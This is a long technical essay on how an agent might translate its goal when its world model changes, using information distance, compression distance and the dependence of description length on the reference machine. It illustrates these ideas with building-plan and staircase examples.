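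Bennett and colleagues' theorem describes in more detail how the 1,000 bits divide. When one direction needs more bits than the other, the two-way program consists of two strings, d and q. The length of d is the difference between the two complexities. The length of q is about the smaller complexity, plus the bits needed to state both complexities. To go from the coarse file to the fine one, the machine attaches d and then applies q. To go back, it applies q and deletes d. In the building, d carries about 980 bits of furniture and q is short, so d looks very much like a residual and q like a bridge.

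The asymmetry depends on being able to delete d without lengthening the program. Bennett and colleagues also consider reversible computers, which can undo every step and so cannot erase information. On these machines, the full program is necessary in both directions. The symmetric distance is the right measure for a conversion that must preserve all information, but an agent that reads an old value from a new state can discard the rest.

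The maximum also ignores differences in the direction that matters. Suppose a 20-bit program and a 900-bit program both recover the old plan from the survey. If we pair each with the same 1,000-bit program for the way back, the maximum is 1,000 for both pairs. The sum is 1,020 for the first pair and 1,900 for the second, so it at least ranks them. The two-part score from the first section also includes the 1,000 bits of furniture, since no bridge can get them from the old plan. But it adds them to the length of each bridge, so they cancel when we compare two bridges between the same models.

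### Should a bridge pay for lost detail?

We want both directions because, measured one way, a simple old model is close to everything. K(M0|M1) can never exceed K(M0) by more than a constant, since a program can print M0 and ignore M1. The button box takes only a few bits to describe, so K(M0|M1) is tiny even if M1 is a model of ocean tides that contains nothing like a button. Bennett and colleagues reject one-way complexity as a distance for this reason, noting that the empty string is easy to compute from any long random string, though intuitively the two are far apart. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, use the example of the *Mona Lisa* and a blank canvas. To turn the painting into the canvas, we only have to say "erase", but the reverse requires a full description of the painting.

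A criterion that counts the bits needed for the way back would also penalize maps that merge too much. The constant map sends all hundred new rooms to old room 1, so recovering the new room would take another 6.6 bits, whereas after the shift it would take none.

Information distance would also penalize good maps, because a useful translation often throws away nearly everything. De Blanc's agent wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature, and an enormous number of arrangements of atoms have the same temperature. Nobody could recover the arrangement from the temperature, but the agent doesn't need to. It needs only the value of each new state, and one-way complexity measures just the information required to compute that value.

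We can keep the one-way direction and still detect the case of the tides by measuring the saving instead of the distance. The saving, K(M0) − K(M0|M1), is the number of bits about M0 that M1 supplies. For the button box and the tides it is about zero, because the shortest program ignores the tides. For the building it is 400 − 20 = 380 bits. Bennett and colleagues prove that this saving, called the mutual information, is the same in both directions up to a logarithmic term. For the building, going from old to new also saves about 400 of 1,400 bits. The choice of direction therefore matters only if we measure how much the models lack rather than how much they share.

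A large saving can occur even when the two models share no definite part. Bennett and colleagues distinguish mutual information from common information, a string that is easy to compute from either x or y alone. They note that two strings can have a lot of mutual information but very little common information. Two models could therefore help to predict each other without sharing any part we could identify as the subject of the old goal.

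### A distance does not return a map

K(M0|M1) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the file M0 when given the file M1. The program does not have to work state by state, or even use its input.

Converting between the plans of two unrelated buildings, each with 100 randomly coloured rooms, takes about 400 bits. One shortest program, up to a constant, is the exclusive-or of the two plans. Another is a plain copy of the target plan, which ignores the other building. Bennett and colleagues use these two possibilities to show that the programs for the two directions can overlap completely or not at all. The exclusive-or combines the plans room by room, so we might take it to define a bridge that pairs each new room with the old room of the same number. But for about 7 more bits, we could first shift one plan cyclically by any number of rooms and get a different pairing. The distance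 is about 400 bits whichever program we choose.

The colouring proof shows the same thing for all pairs of strings. Its conversion program is the name of a colour in a graph that the machine builds as it runs, and no part of the program specifies which new state corresponds to which old one.

When two models are long and mostly agree, the shortest program probably contains something like a bridge. For the circular building with shifted numbers, it would be hard to find a much shorter program than "shift by 30 and correct five colours". But someone still has to decide which part of the program is the bridge and which is the corrections. An agent could do this for a short program in a familiar language, though it would be much harder for a program found by exhaustive search.

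Information distance also does not show ties between maps. The two one-to-one maps for the button box give opposite goals, but there is only one pair of files and therefore only one distance. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes a measure that does respond to the number of programs. It treats a program as the description of a set of objects, and compares the programs whose sets contain x with those whose sets contain both x and y. A temperature-like parameter controls how much weight long programs get. At low temperature, only the shortest program counts and the measure reduces to K(y|x). At higher temperatures, the number of distinct programs also counts, with trivial padding cancelled out. Two objects can therefore be more similar if several essentially different programs relate them. That may be sensible for similarity, but an agent with several equally short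 bridges has a harder choice, and a higher similarity score does not help it choose.

Counting every program also changes the information distance only slightly. Bauwens considers the probability that a random sequence of bits, read as a program, converts x to y and also y to x, which is a sum over all programs that convert both ways. He proves that −log₂ of the largest such probability, over all choices of machine, equals max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} to within a constant.

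The maximum satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant, so the distance from M0 to a third model M2 is at most the distance from M0 to M1 plus the distance from M1 to M2. This limits only lengths. If an agent changes its model twice, the inequality doesn't imply that translating its goal in two steps gives the same result as translating it directly.

### From bits to a ratio

A thousand bits is a large difference between two short files and a small one between two long files. Vitányi and colleagues illustrate this with bacteria. The genome of *E. coli* is about 4.8 million bases long, and that of its relative *H. influenzae* only 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the information distance, which therefore puts *H. influenzae* nearer to *A. fulgidus*, a remote species with 2.18 million bases. Their remedy is the normalized information distance (NID):

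NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance runs from 0 for strings that determine each other to 1 for strings with nothing in common, apart from small errors. Simpler denominators don't work. Dividing by string length breaks the triangle inequality. Dividing by K(x,y) gives 1/2 instead of 1 for two unrelated strings of complexity n, because converting either string into the other takes n bits and describing the pair takes 2n.

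In the building with furniture, the NID is 1,000/1,400, or 0.71. If the survey recorded 20 bits of detail per room, it would be 2,000/2,400, or 0.83, and with 100 bits per room it would be 0.96. As the new model becomes more precise, the NID approaches the score of two unrelated models, although the instruction "delete the furniture column" still recovers the old plan perfectly. Normalizing corrects for file size, but added detail still increases the distance. A one-way ratio, K(M0|M1)/K(M0), would stay at 20/400, or 0.05, in all three cases.

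K has no general algorithm, so practical work replaces it with the output of a real compressor such as gzip. The conditional terms look like an obstacle, because an ordinary compressor takes one file. But up to logarithmic terms, the complexity of a pair is the complexity of one member plus the conditional complexity of the other. The larger conditional complexity is therefore about K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}, where xy is the two strings end to end. Writing C for compressed size, we get the normalized compression distance (NCD):

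NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose M0 compresses to 1,000 bytes, M1 to 1,200, and their concatenation to 1,400. Then the NCD is (1,400 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.33. Once the compressor has processed M0, it needs 400 more bytes for M1, a third of what M1 takes alone. The same sizes give an estimate of 1,400 − 1,200 = 200 bytes to get M0 from M1. The NCD omits this second figure, which is the one that matters for translating a utility function.

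### What the compressor has to do

The formula gives a sensible distance only if the compressor behaves roughly as K does. Vitányi and colleagues call a compressor normal if an empty file takes no space and four other conditions hold, each up to a logarithmic error:

- A second copy of a file adds nothing: C(xx) = C(x).
- Adding a file never makes the result smaller: C(xy) ≥ C(x).
- The order of the files doesn't matter: C(xy) = C(yx).
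- C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz), which leads to the triangle inequality.

With a normal compressor, the NCD lies between 0 and 1 and is a metric, up to errors that shrink as the files grow. Real compressors meet the conditions for normality to varying degrees. For example, gzip can only find matches within the previous 32 kilobytes. If we join two copies of a 100-kilobyte file with no internal repetition, the first copy is too far back for gzip to match the second against it. C(xx) is then 2C(x), and the NCD between the file and itself is 1. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, advise that both files together should fit in the compressor's window.

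World models raise a more serious difficulty, because a bridge often amounts to a change of names. Suppose the new survey of the 100 rooms uses the same sixteen letters for colours as the old plan, but assigns them differently. There are 16! ways to reassign them, so 45 bits are enough to specify the right one, and the NID is about 45/400, or 0.11. A compressor that searches for repeated strings would find only chance repetitions between the two files, so it would need about 400 bits for each file, and the NCD would be close to 1. Reversing the order of a file has a similar effect. Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation*, complain that researchers often estimate information distance and related quantities wrongly.

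No compressor can avoid such failures entirely. We can approach the information distance from above by running programs and noting shorter converters as they turn up. The NID is a ratio of two quantities that can each be approached this way, as *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (2009) observes, but *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) proves that no algorithm approaches the ratio itself steadily from above or from below. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (2020) shows that, for any error bound smaller than 1/2, no computable function stays within that bound of the NID for all pairs of strings, and neither does any function that we can only approach steadily from one side. Since the NID lies between 0 and 1, a function that always returns 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so no algorithm can do appreciably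 better in the worst case.

This result covers only the worst case and leaves open how well the NCD does on ordinary files. But it means that an NCD has no guaranteed margin of error. Each compressed size, plus a constant for the decompressor, is an upper bound on a complexity, but the NCD subtracts one such bound from another and divides by a third, so the result could be too high or too low.

### A family tree without an alignment

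The NCD became known as a clustering method through work such as Cilibrasi and Vitányi's *Clustering by Compression*, which used no background knowledge of the subject. Vitányi and colleagues describe a well-known experiment on the complete mitochondrial genomes, each about 18,000 bases long, of 20 mammals. Biologists disagreed about which two of primates, rodents and ferungulates (a group that includes cats, horses and whales) were most closely related. The usual method compared individual proteins, but half of the proteins supported one tree and half supported another. The researchers compressed each genome alone and each pair together, computed a 20 × 20 table of distances, and built a tree from it. The tree grouped primates with ferungulates, and every branch agreed with the classification that biologists accepted in 2008.

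The usual way to compare two genomes starts from an alignment, which matches each position in one sequence to a position in the other. The NCD needs no alignment, which Vitányi and colleagues count as an advantage. But a bridge between two world models plays the same role as an alignment between two genomes, so the NCD succeeds at comparing genomes by skipping the kind of matching that the agent has to do.

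In a second experiment, researchers used gzip to compare translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 16 languages, and the resulting tree placed English among the Romance languages. English is a Germanic language with many words from French and Latin, and the compression results reflected that vocabulary. Vitányi and colleagues say the distance accounts for the dominant feature that two objects share. An old goal might concern a minor feature of the old model, which hardly affects the file size.

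### Language models as compressors

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can be used as a code. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) computes the code length of a text x given a context c by adding up −log₂ p over the tokens of x, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the text before it. This code length is an upper bound on K(x|c), up to a constant, for a reference machine that has the model, its tokenizer and the formatting rules built in.

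Such a model can estimate one-way complexities without joining files and subtracting. We could put M1 in the context and measure the bits needed to encode M0, or do the reverse. *Approximating Human-Like Few-shot Learning with GPT-based Compression* (2023) computed both conditional lengths and the joint length to score the similarity of two texts.

Models of this kind also compress better than older programs. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas report that gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes. In September 2026, the leading entry in a public benchmark, which uses neural networks, reached about 97 megabytes, including the size of the program. Experiments with language models don't support the expectation of Vitányi and colleagues that a better compressor would give a better distance. In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*,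 Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) turned popular language models into lossless compressors and used the NCD to classify texts by their nearest neighbours. They found that compression rate alone did not predict accuracy.

The 2026 survey repeats the warning and offers a likely explanation. Two texts placed end to end don't resemble a language model's training text, so the model is poor at using one to predict the other. This matters for world models because a building plan followed by a survey of the building in different notation would resemble the training text even less.

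Savings are also hard to interpret. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measures how many bits Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models of different sizes save on a stretch of text, given the preceding text as context. The paper uses the saving as a proxy for mutual information but cautions that it need not equal the mutual information or even bound it. The saving is a difference between two code lengths, and the model may be inefficient by different amounts with and without the context.

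Some recent work still prefers conventional compressors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compresses text generated by 38 language models to estimate how different the models are. It uses PPMd, which predicts each symbol from the symbols just before it. The paper notes that PPMd carries an adaptive statistical model over from one text to the next, while dictionary compressors carry over a list of phrases. So the shared information a compressor detects between two files depends on what it can carry over from one to the other.

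### Using a compressor to compare bridges

The most direct use of the NCD would be to check whether two models have anything in common before looking for a bridge. A low value is good evidence that they do, because the decompressor can rebuild the second file from the first with few extra bytes. The renamed colours show why a high value is only weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

A bridge can also provide the alignment that the compressor lacks. For each candidate φ, we could write out the file that M0 predicts for the new model, with the old entry for φ(s) in the place of each new state s. We could then compute the NCD between this prediction and M1. Take the circular building from the first section, with its shifted numbering and five corrected colours, and suppose the compressor is ideal, so that it achieves the bit counts given there:

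| Bridge | Bits for the prediction file | Extra bits for M1 | NCD | L(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 30 rooms | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Lookup table | 400 | 0 | 0 | 664 |
| Constant map | 4 | 400 | 1 | 10 |

The NCD leaves out L(φ), so the lookup table scores best, as before. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas prove that if all the candidate context files have the same compressed size, choosing the one with the lowest NCD is the same as choosing the one that leaves the fewest extra bits for the target. The prediction files for the shift and the table are the same size, so the NCD ranks them by their residuals alone.

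To recover the two-part score, we would have to drop the division, keep the extra bits for M1, and add the compressed size of φ. The compressor then encodes the residual, which saves the designer from inventing a code by hand as we did for the corridor. This would be most useful for models whose regularities nobody has listed. The survey by Hurwitz and colleagues lists text, malware and DNA among the things people have compared by compression, but not maps between world models.

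This approach needs large models. De Blanc's new corridor takes 31 bits in total, under four bytes, and gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to any file. The best corridor map saved 2.87 bits and beat its rivals by 0.43 bits. Both differences are smaller than a byte, so file sizes in whole bytes can't measure them. The overhead would hardly matter for a model of many thousands of bytes, but two bridges that differ only in how they treat a few states could still produce files of the same size.

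## Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a shortest program depends on the programming language, just as the size of a compressed file depends on the compressor. The invariance theorem bounds this dependence by a constant, which matters little for a string of a billion bits but a great deal when the description lengths of two maps differ by twenty bits.

### The length of an interpreter

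A machine U is universal if it can run the programs of every other machine V with the help of an interpreter. The interpreter is a string x such that U, given x followed by p, outputs whatever V outputs when given p. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, writes K_U(V) for the length of the shortest interpreter and proves the theorem in a few lines. Let p be the shortest program that makes V output a string s. Then x followed by p makes U output s, so

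K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

Exchanging the machines gives K_V(s) ≤ K_V(U) + K_U(s). Neither interpreter depends on s, so for every string s, K_U(s) and K_V(s) differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

We can use the same inequalities to find when a change of machine can affect the choice of a bridge. Suppose we code the residual by the fixed rule from the first section, −log₂ p bits for each entry of M1, so that only L(φ) depends on the machine. Going from U to V can shorten one bridge by at most K_U(V) bits and lengthen another by at most K_V(U) bits. If one bridge's total code length on U is shorter than another's by more than K_U(V) + K_V(U) bits, it is therefore also shorter on V. If the difference is smaller, the order may change.

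### A machine with the wrong bridge built in

Müller gives an example of how large the disagreement can be. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly needs about a million bits to describe it. A second machine outputs s when its input is 0, so it can describe s in one bit. When the input starts with 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. The second machine is therefore also universal, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added to the front.

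We can do the same with a bridge. In the circular building of 100 rooms, the goal was old room 17, and the shift by 30 sends new room 87 there. Suppose old room 52 has the same colour as old room 17. A deviant bridge follows the shift everywhere except that it exchanges these two rooms, so new room 22 goes to old room 17 and becomes the goal. The exchange leaves the same residual as the shift, 60 bits, since we count only colours. Assume that it takes 20 bits more to state. The altered machine outputs the exchange when its input is 0 and runs ordinary programs after a 1:

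| Bridge | Residual | Total on the ordinary machine | Total on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 30 rooms | 60 | 80 | 81 |
| Exchange | 60 | 100 | 61 |
| Constant map | 400 | 410 | 411 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 664 | 665 |

The goal moves from new room 87 to new room 22, and the only cost is one extra bit for every other program.

Building a bridge δ into the reference machine shortens δ by L(δ) − 1 bits and lengthens every other bridge by 1 bit, which reverses any comparison that δ lost by fewer than L(δ) bits. L(δ) is also roughly the length of the interpreter that the ordinary machine needs to run the altered one, because the interpreter has to contain a description of δ. For example, the lookup table takes 664 bits and lost to the shift by 584, so building the table into the machine would reduce its total to 1 bit and reverse the result.

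Building a bridge into the reference machine shortens its program but leaves its residual unchanged. With the constant map built in, its total would be 401 bits, and the shift would still be chosen, with a total of 81. A designer could make the constant map the choice by lengthening all other programs. If ordinary programs had to start with 400 ones, the shift's total would be 480 bits, more than the constant map's 401.

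*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that long prefixes of this kind can make AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises a reward signal, indifferent to what it does. AIXI averages over all programs that could be its environment and gives shorter ones more weight. On one of the paper's machines, every program starts with m extra bits, which the machine combines with the agent's first m actions by exclusive-or. Averaged over all possible prefixes, those actions make no difference to what the agent expects, so if it lives for only m steps, it has no reason to prefer any policy.

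### Why more observations don't help

The usual reply is that the constant becomes negligible as data accumulate, which is correct for predicting a sequence. Suppose a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives one of them an initial weight w. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that this average assigns the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns them. The predictor's code for the data is therefore at most −log₂ w bits longer than the hypothesis's own code, however long the sequence becomes. If a poor choice of machine makes the true hypothesis 1,000 bits longer, the predictor loses at most about 1,000 more bits in total.

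Sterkenburg points out that if we first fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol they assign to it converge. But if we take one particular sequence and choose the machines afterwards, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything".

Choosing a bridge is like the case of one particular sequence, because we code the new model, which has a fixed size and makes the same predictions with any bridge. If we convert lengths to probabilities, each extra bit halves the probability of a bridge. On the altered machine, the exchange is 20 bits shorter than the shift, so the odds in its favour are about a million to one. These odds don't change with further observations, even after a million more that M1 predicted correctly.

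Leike and Hutter prove a similar result about a hypothesis that an agent never tests. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives it zero reward forever after its first deviation. They choose a reference machine that assigns weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the ordinary average over environments. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so the punishing environment's share of the total weight stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% for ε = 0.01. AIXI then follows π as long as it expects π to earn a reward of more than ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

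"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that there is an invariance theorem for AIXI's predictions but none for AIXI itself. The theorem limits how much a description length can change when the reference machine changes. But an agent acts on whichever option comes out best, and a small change in length can make a completely different option best.

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, as does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). An agent that deviates from π once will find out whether the punishment is real. No similar experiment can test a bridge, as the button box showed.

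### Where the constant does wash out

More data can help if it makes the new model larger. Suppose the 100 rooms are part of a much bigger complex that the old plan covers and that is still being surveyed. The shift by 30 needs about 0.6 bits of corrections per room, while a shift by 31 needs about 4 because it matches colours only by chance. If the shift by 31 is 1,000 bits shorter to describe on some machine, the shift by 30 will still have the shorter total description after about 300 rooms.

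Adding rooms does not help rule out the exchange, because the exchange differs from the shift in only two places. Even if old rooms 17 and 52 had different colours, the exchange would need only two more corrections, however many rooms the surveyors added. More detail about the same rooms is more useful. If the residual also covers the moves between rooms, the exchange needs eight corrections for them, one for each of the two moves into and the two moves out of each exchanged room. Each correction specifies one of 200 moves and one of 100 rooms, which takes about 14.3 bits, so the eight take about 114. The shift then has the shorter description even on the altered machine, at 81 bits against 175 for the exchange.

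An agent could also change its model many times, and we could score all the bridges in one message, so that the sender needs an interpreter only once. Let c be K_U(V) + K_V(U). By the earlier inequalities, the list of bridges we select using V takes at most c more bits on U than the list we select using U. If c is 1,000 and each bridge that differs between the lists adds at least 20 bits on U, then the lists differ in at most 50 bridges, however many times the agent changes its model.

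This is much like the limit on a predictor's losses. It is less reassuring for an agent that changes its model only once, because its bridge could be one of the 50. It also doesn't help with exact ties. In the button box, for example, the wrong bridge adds no bits, so two machines could disagree every time.

### The search for a natural machine

The altered machine is obviously contrived, so we might hope to define "contrived" and exclude such machines. Müller starts by observing that contrived machines are hard to imitate. The altered machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs a full description of the built-in string to imitate the altered one.

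He imagines feeding random bits to a universal machine, one at a time. Each bit in effect turns the machine into another one, which takes the remaining bits as its input. If only one of the two possible bits would leave the machine universal, the process always takes that bit. In the long run, the process should visit easily imitated machines more often. The share of time it spends at each machine could then be that machine's weight in an average over all of them.

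Müller proves that no such long-run shares exist. He constructs an infinite sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which i random bits turn Mᵢ into Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … converges to about 0.289, so the process has at least that chance of following the sequence forever and never returning to where it began. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates a slightly modified copy of itself.

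Long-run shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine resets to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input, but someone has to choose that string and that machine. Müller also proves that no such set can be the only natural one, because renaming the outputs of all its machines by any computable rule gives another set that works just as well. He expects every attempt to eliminate machine dependence to meet this obstacle, since someone always has to decide which strings stand for which objects. For example, a description of a gas could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first.

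In the button box, swapping the names "on" and "off" turns one of the one-to-one bridges into the other. If a set of machines includes the renamed version of each of its members, Müller's theorems give the two bridges equal weight, so the agent still cannot choose between them. If the set gives more weight to one bridge, the renamed set gives more weight to the other, and there is equal reason to consider it natural.

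Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. They also consider a simpler rule, which admits a machine only if it and some reference machine have short interpreters for each other, but they object that someone still has to choose the reference machine. The rule also admits some harmful machines, such as the one that ties AIXI to a policy π, when π is simple. Ordinary programs need a prefix of only 10 bits to run on that machine when ε is 0.001. The interpreter in the other direction consists mainly of descriptions of the reference machine, π and ε, so it is short for a policy such as "do nothing".

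Sterkenburg notes that arguments for a most natural machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the world. For bridges, these would be assumptions about the goal. Someone who prefers a language in which shifts are short and exchanges are long already assumes that the goal depends on a room's place in the circle. That assumption may be right, but defending it takes an argument about what the designers wanted, not just the claim that the language is natural.

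Sterkenburg's chapter raises another difficulty. A universal predictor should learn every computable pattern, and its predictions should be computable, but an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that no predictor can meet both requirements. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence in which each bit is one the predictor considered at most 50% likely, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Solomonoff's predictors learn every computable pattern, so they can't be computable.

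Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Neth drew from this argument in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory respond to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing out that predictors based on different machines converge, and they recommend computable approximations because the predictors themselves are uncomputable. But two computable approximations need not converge, so defenders cannot give both answers.

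The criterion for bridges is in a worse position, because we can't defend it by appealing to convergence, even with unlimited computing power. Approximation adds to the arbitrariness, since, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. Similarly, for any ranking of a finite list of bridges, we could build a universal machine on which their total lengths produce that ranking.

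### Counting every program

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares proposes a different measure of complexity. It adds up 2^(−length) over all programs that compute a function, not just the shortest, and takes −log₂ of the sum. Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one that is 8 bits shorter. The result is a cross-entropy. It measures, in bits, how surprised we would be to learn that this function is the true one if we had expected a random program in the language.

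Soares makes this change because programs often contain arbitrary conventions. A program that draws a room has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, such as the centre or a corner. Stating the choice takes bits, but every choice leads to a similarly short program, so Soares thinks the choice shouldn't make the scene more complex. He also argues that the laws of physics seem to require many such choices, and takes this as evidence that his measure better describes the simplicity of the actual world.

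Some of the arbitrariness in coding bridges is of this kind. In a circle of 100 rooms, "30 rooms forward" and "70 rooms back" are the same shift. If these are its only short descriptions and they are equally long, Soares's measure makes the shift 1 bit shorter than either description. That is more than the 0.43 bits that separated the best maps for de Blanc's corridor, so a language that happened to have two equally short expressions for one of those maps could change which map is shortest.

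But the number of short programs also depends on the language, as the length of the shortest one does. On the altered machine, random input produces the exchange more than half of the time, so Soares's measure gives it less than 1 bit. Every other bridge is again exactly 1 bit longer than on the ordinary machine. After readers commented on the proposal, Soares added that for any finite string the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends on the language.

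### A language fixed in advance, and a margin

One partial remedy is to choose the language before the new model arrives, so that nobody can design the machine to suit a particular bridge. The natural choice is the language in which the designers wrote M0, because they also stated the goal in it. In the building example, the old plan already has room numbers and an order of rooms, so "30 rooms further on" is a short phrase in that language, while describing the exchange requires naming two more rooms.

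The old language isn't enough by itself, though, because a bridge takes new states as its input. The designers have to add a way of referring to these states, but its description is the same for all bridges and cancels when we compare them. They also need operations on the new states, and each operation they make basic shortens the bridges that use it. Classical physics, for example, has a word for temperature but none for the operations on a quantum state that might recover it. M0 may also have more than one language. The old corridor can be described by a set of tables or by the phrase "four rooms in a row", and the two descriptions make different bridges short.

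Another remedy is to accept a winner only if it wins by more than a stated margin. To guard against a change between two particular languages, the margin must be the sum of the lengths of their interpreters. If each interpreter takes a kilobyte, the margin is about 16,000 bits, and none of the small examples so far has a winner by that much. A smaller margin protects against fewer changes of language. With a margin of 100 bits, the shift still beats the constant map and the lookup table, but not the exchange, which is only 20 bits behind.

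About six rooms share each colour, so there are about five such exchanges. Each makes a different new room the goal, which leaves the agent with about six possible goals. If the residual also covers the moves, every exchange between rooms that aren't close together falls more than 100 bits behind and is eliminated. Designers can therefore gain more by including more of both models in the comparison than by arguing about the margin.

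An agent with several bridges left can sometimes act without choosing between them, like the walking agent in de Blanc's corridor. If the remaining bridges recommend different actions, the agent could ask its designers, or it could average over the bridges and give shorter ones more weight. But those weights would also depend on the reference machine. On the altered machine, with only colours in the residual, the exchange would get about a million times the weight of the shift.

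## Ten positions seen as a hundred: the shortest map or the shortest utility function

All the scores so far apply to the map between world models, and the agent derives its new utilities from the map with the best score. An agent could instead search for the new utility function directly and prefer a short one. Thomas Colthurst proposed something close to this in a 2013 reply to de Blanc, because he thought that even the right map could give the wrong goal.

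### A staircase

In Colthurst's example, a robot believes the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. It wants to reach the high end, so U(x) = x. It then learns there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. The bridge is φ(x) = floor(x/10), which divides by ten and drops the remainder. The translated utility U∘φ is a staircase, with 0 for positions 0 to 9, 1 for 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 for 90 to 99.

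A robot with this utility has no reason to move from position 90 to position 99. If it can choose between position 49 for certain and a coin toss between 40 and 50, it chooses the toss, because the toss is worth 4.5 on average and position 49 only 4. Colthurst thinks the robot really wants something smooth, like U′(x) = x/10, under which position 49 is worth 4.9 and the toss 4.5.

His remedy starts with a prior over all utility functions on the new positions, which measures how plausible each one is as a goal. The robot then picks the most plausible function whose average over each block of ten equals that block's old value. For example, the values of positions 40 to 49 must average 4.

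His own smooth function, x/10, fails this test because its average over block k is k + 0.45 instead of k. Over positions 40 to 49, for example, the average is 4.45. The line that passes is (x − 4.5)/10. Subtracting a constant from a utility function changes no choice, so the slip is harmless, but it shows that the constraint is stricter than the robot's preferences require.

Colthurst gives three examples of what the prior might favour:

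- Smoothness: nearby states should have similar utilities, where two states are near if the robot's actions can shift probability from one to the other.
- Symmetry: if some transformation of the states fits the way the robot's actions work, the utility function should stay the same under it.
- Simplicity: a short and fast program should compute the utility function.

If we measure smoothness by the largest jump between neighbouring positions, the line (x − 4.5)/10 is the smoothest choice. The averages of the first and last blocks must differ by 9, and that difference is the average of ten rises over 90 steps each, from position 0 to 90, from 1 to 91 and so on. If no step rises by more than 0.1, every one of these rises must be exactly 9 and every step exactly 0.1, so this line is the only solution. Other measures of smoothness give different results. Minimising the sum of the squared jumps,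 for example, would flatten the line towards both ends.

Symmetry doesn't help here. The line's only symmetry is the reflection that swaps its ends, and a utility function unchanged by that reflection would give both ends the same utility, which the constraint forbids.

Simplicity favours the staircase. We can compare the functions as expressions in the programming language Python, where `//` divides and drops the remainder:

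| Function | Expression | Characters | Average over block k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | `x//10` | 5 | k |
| Shifted line | `x/10-.45` | 8 | k |
| Colthurst's line | `x/10` | 4 | k + 0.45 |
| The position itself | `x` | 1 | 10k + 4.5 |

Only the first two meet the constraint, and the staircase is shorter. We could relax the constraint to let the averages be any rising linear function of the old values, since changing the scale or the zero of a utility function doesn't change preferences. Then all four functions qualify, and the shortest is `x`, which gives the same preferences as Colthurst's line. But if the robot's program receives each position as two digits, a and b, the staircase is just `a`, which is shorter than the line, `10*a+b`. Whether the shortest function is the smooth one therefore depends on the scale that the constraint imposes and on the format of the states.

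### Blurring the map, and the length of a step

One reader replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's φ can return a probability distribution, so U∘φ need not jump. For example, position 47 could map to old position 4 with probability 3/4 and old position 5 with probability 1/4, giving it a value of 4.25.

This reply fails at the ends under Colthurst's constraint. An average of old utilities must lie between 0 and 9. The first block must average 0, so all ten of its positions must be worth 0. Likewise, all ten in the last block must be worth 9. So no stochastic map can satisfy the constraint and make position 99 better than position 90. The reply succeeds under the relaxed constraint. A map can send x to floor(x/11) or to the next old position up, with probabilities that make the average exactly x/11, and the resulting utility function gives the same preferences as the line.

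Colthurst's example doesn't specify how far an action moves the robot, and that distance affects both the bridge and how much harm the staircase does. If "right" and "left" move the robot ten new positions, and it stays put when there isn't room, then floor(x/10) predicts all 200 moves correctly (two from each of 100 positions). But the last digit of the robot's position never changes, so the staircase and the line differ only by an amount that the robot can't affect, and it behaves the same way with either.

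If each action moves the robot one new position, the staircase does change its behaviour, but floor(x/10) is then a poor map between the models. M0 predicts that every step changes the old position, so with this map it gets only 38 of the 200 moves right. Mapping each position to its last digit, `x%10`, gets 182 right and is one character shorter than `x//10`. If the robot can see when it is at an end, as in the corridor, each map gets 18 of the 100 readings wrong. The last digit would then have a better two-part score than the floor, and the translated utility would be a sawtooth on which position 9 is as good as 99 and position 10 is as bad as 0.

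Colthurst's complaint is strongest if the robot gains finer movements along with its finer model, so that M0 makes no predictions about them. This seems realistic to me, since people often learn to manipulate small things soon after they learn to see them.

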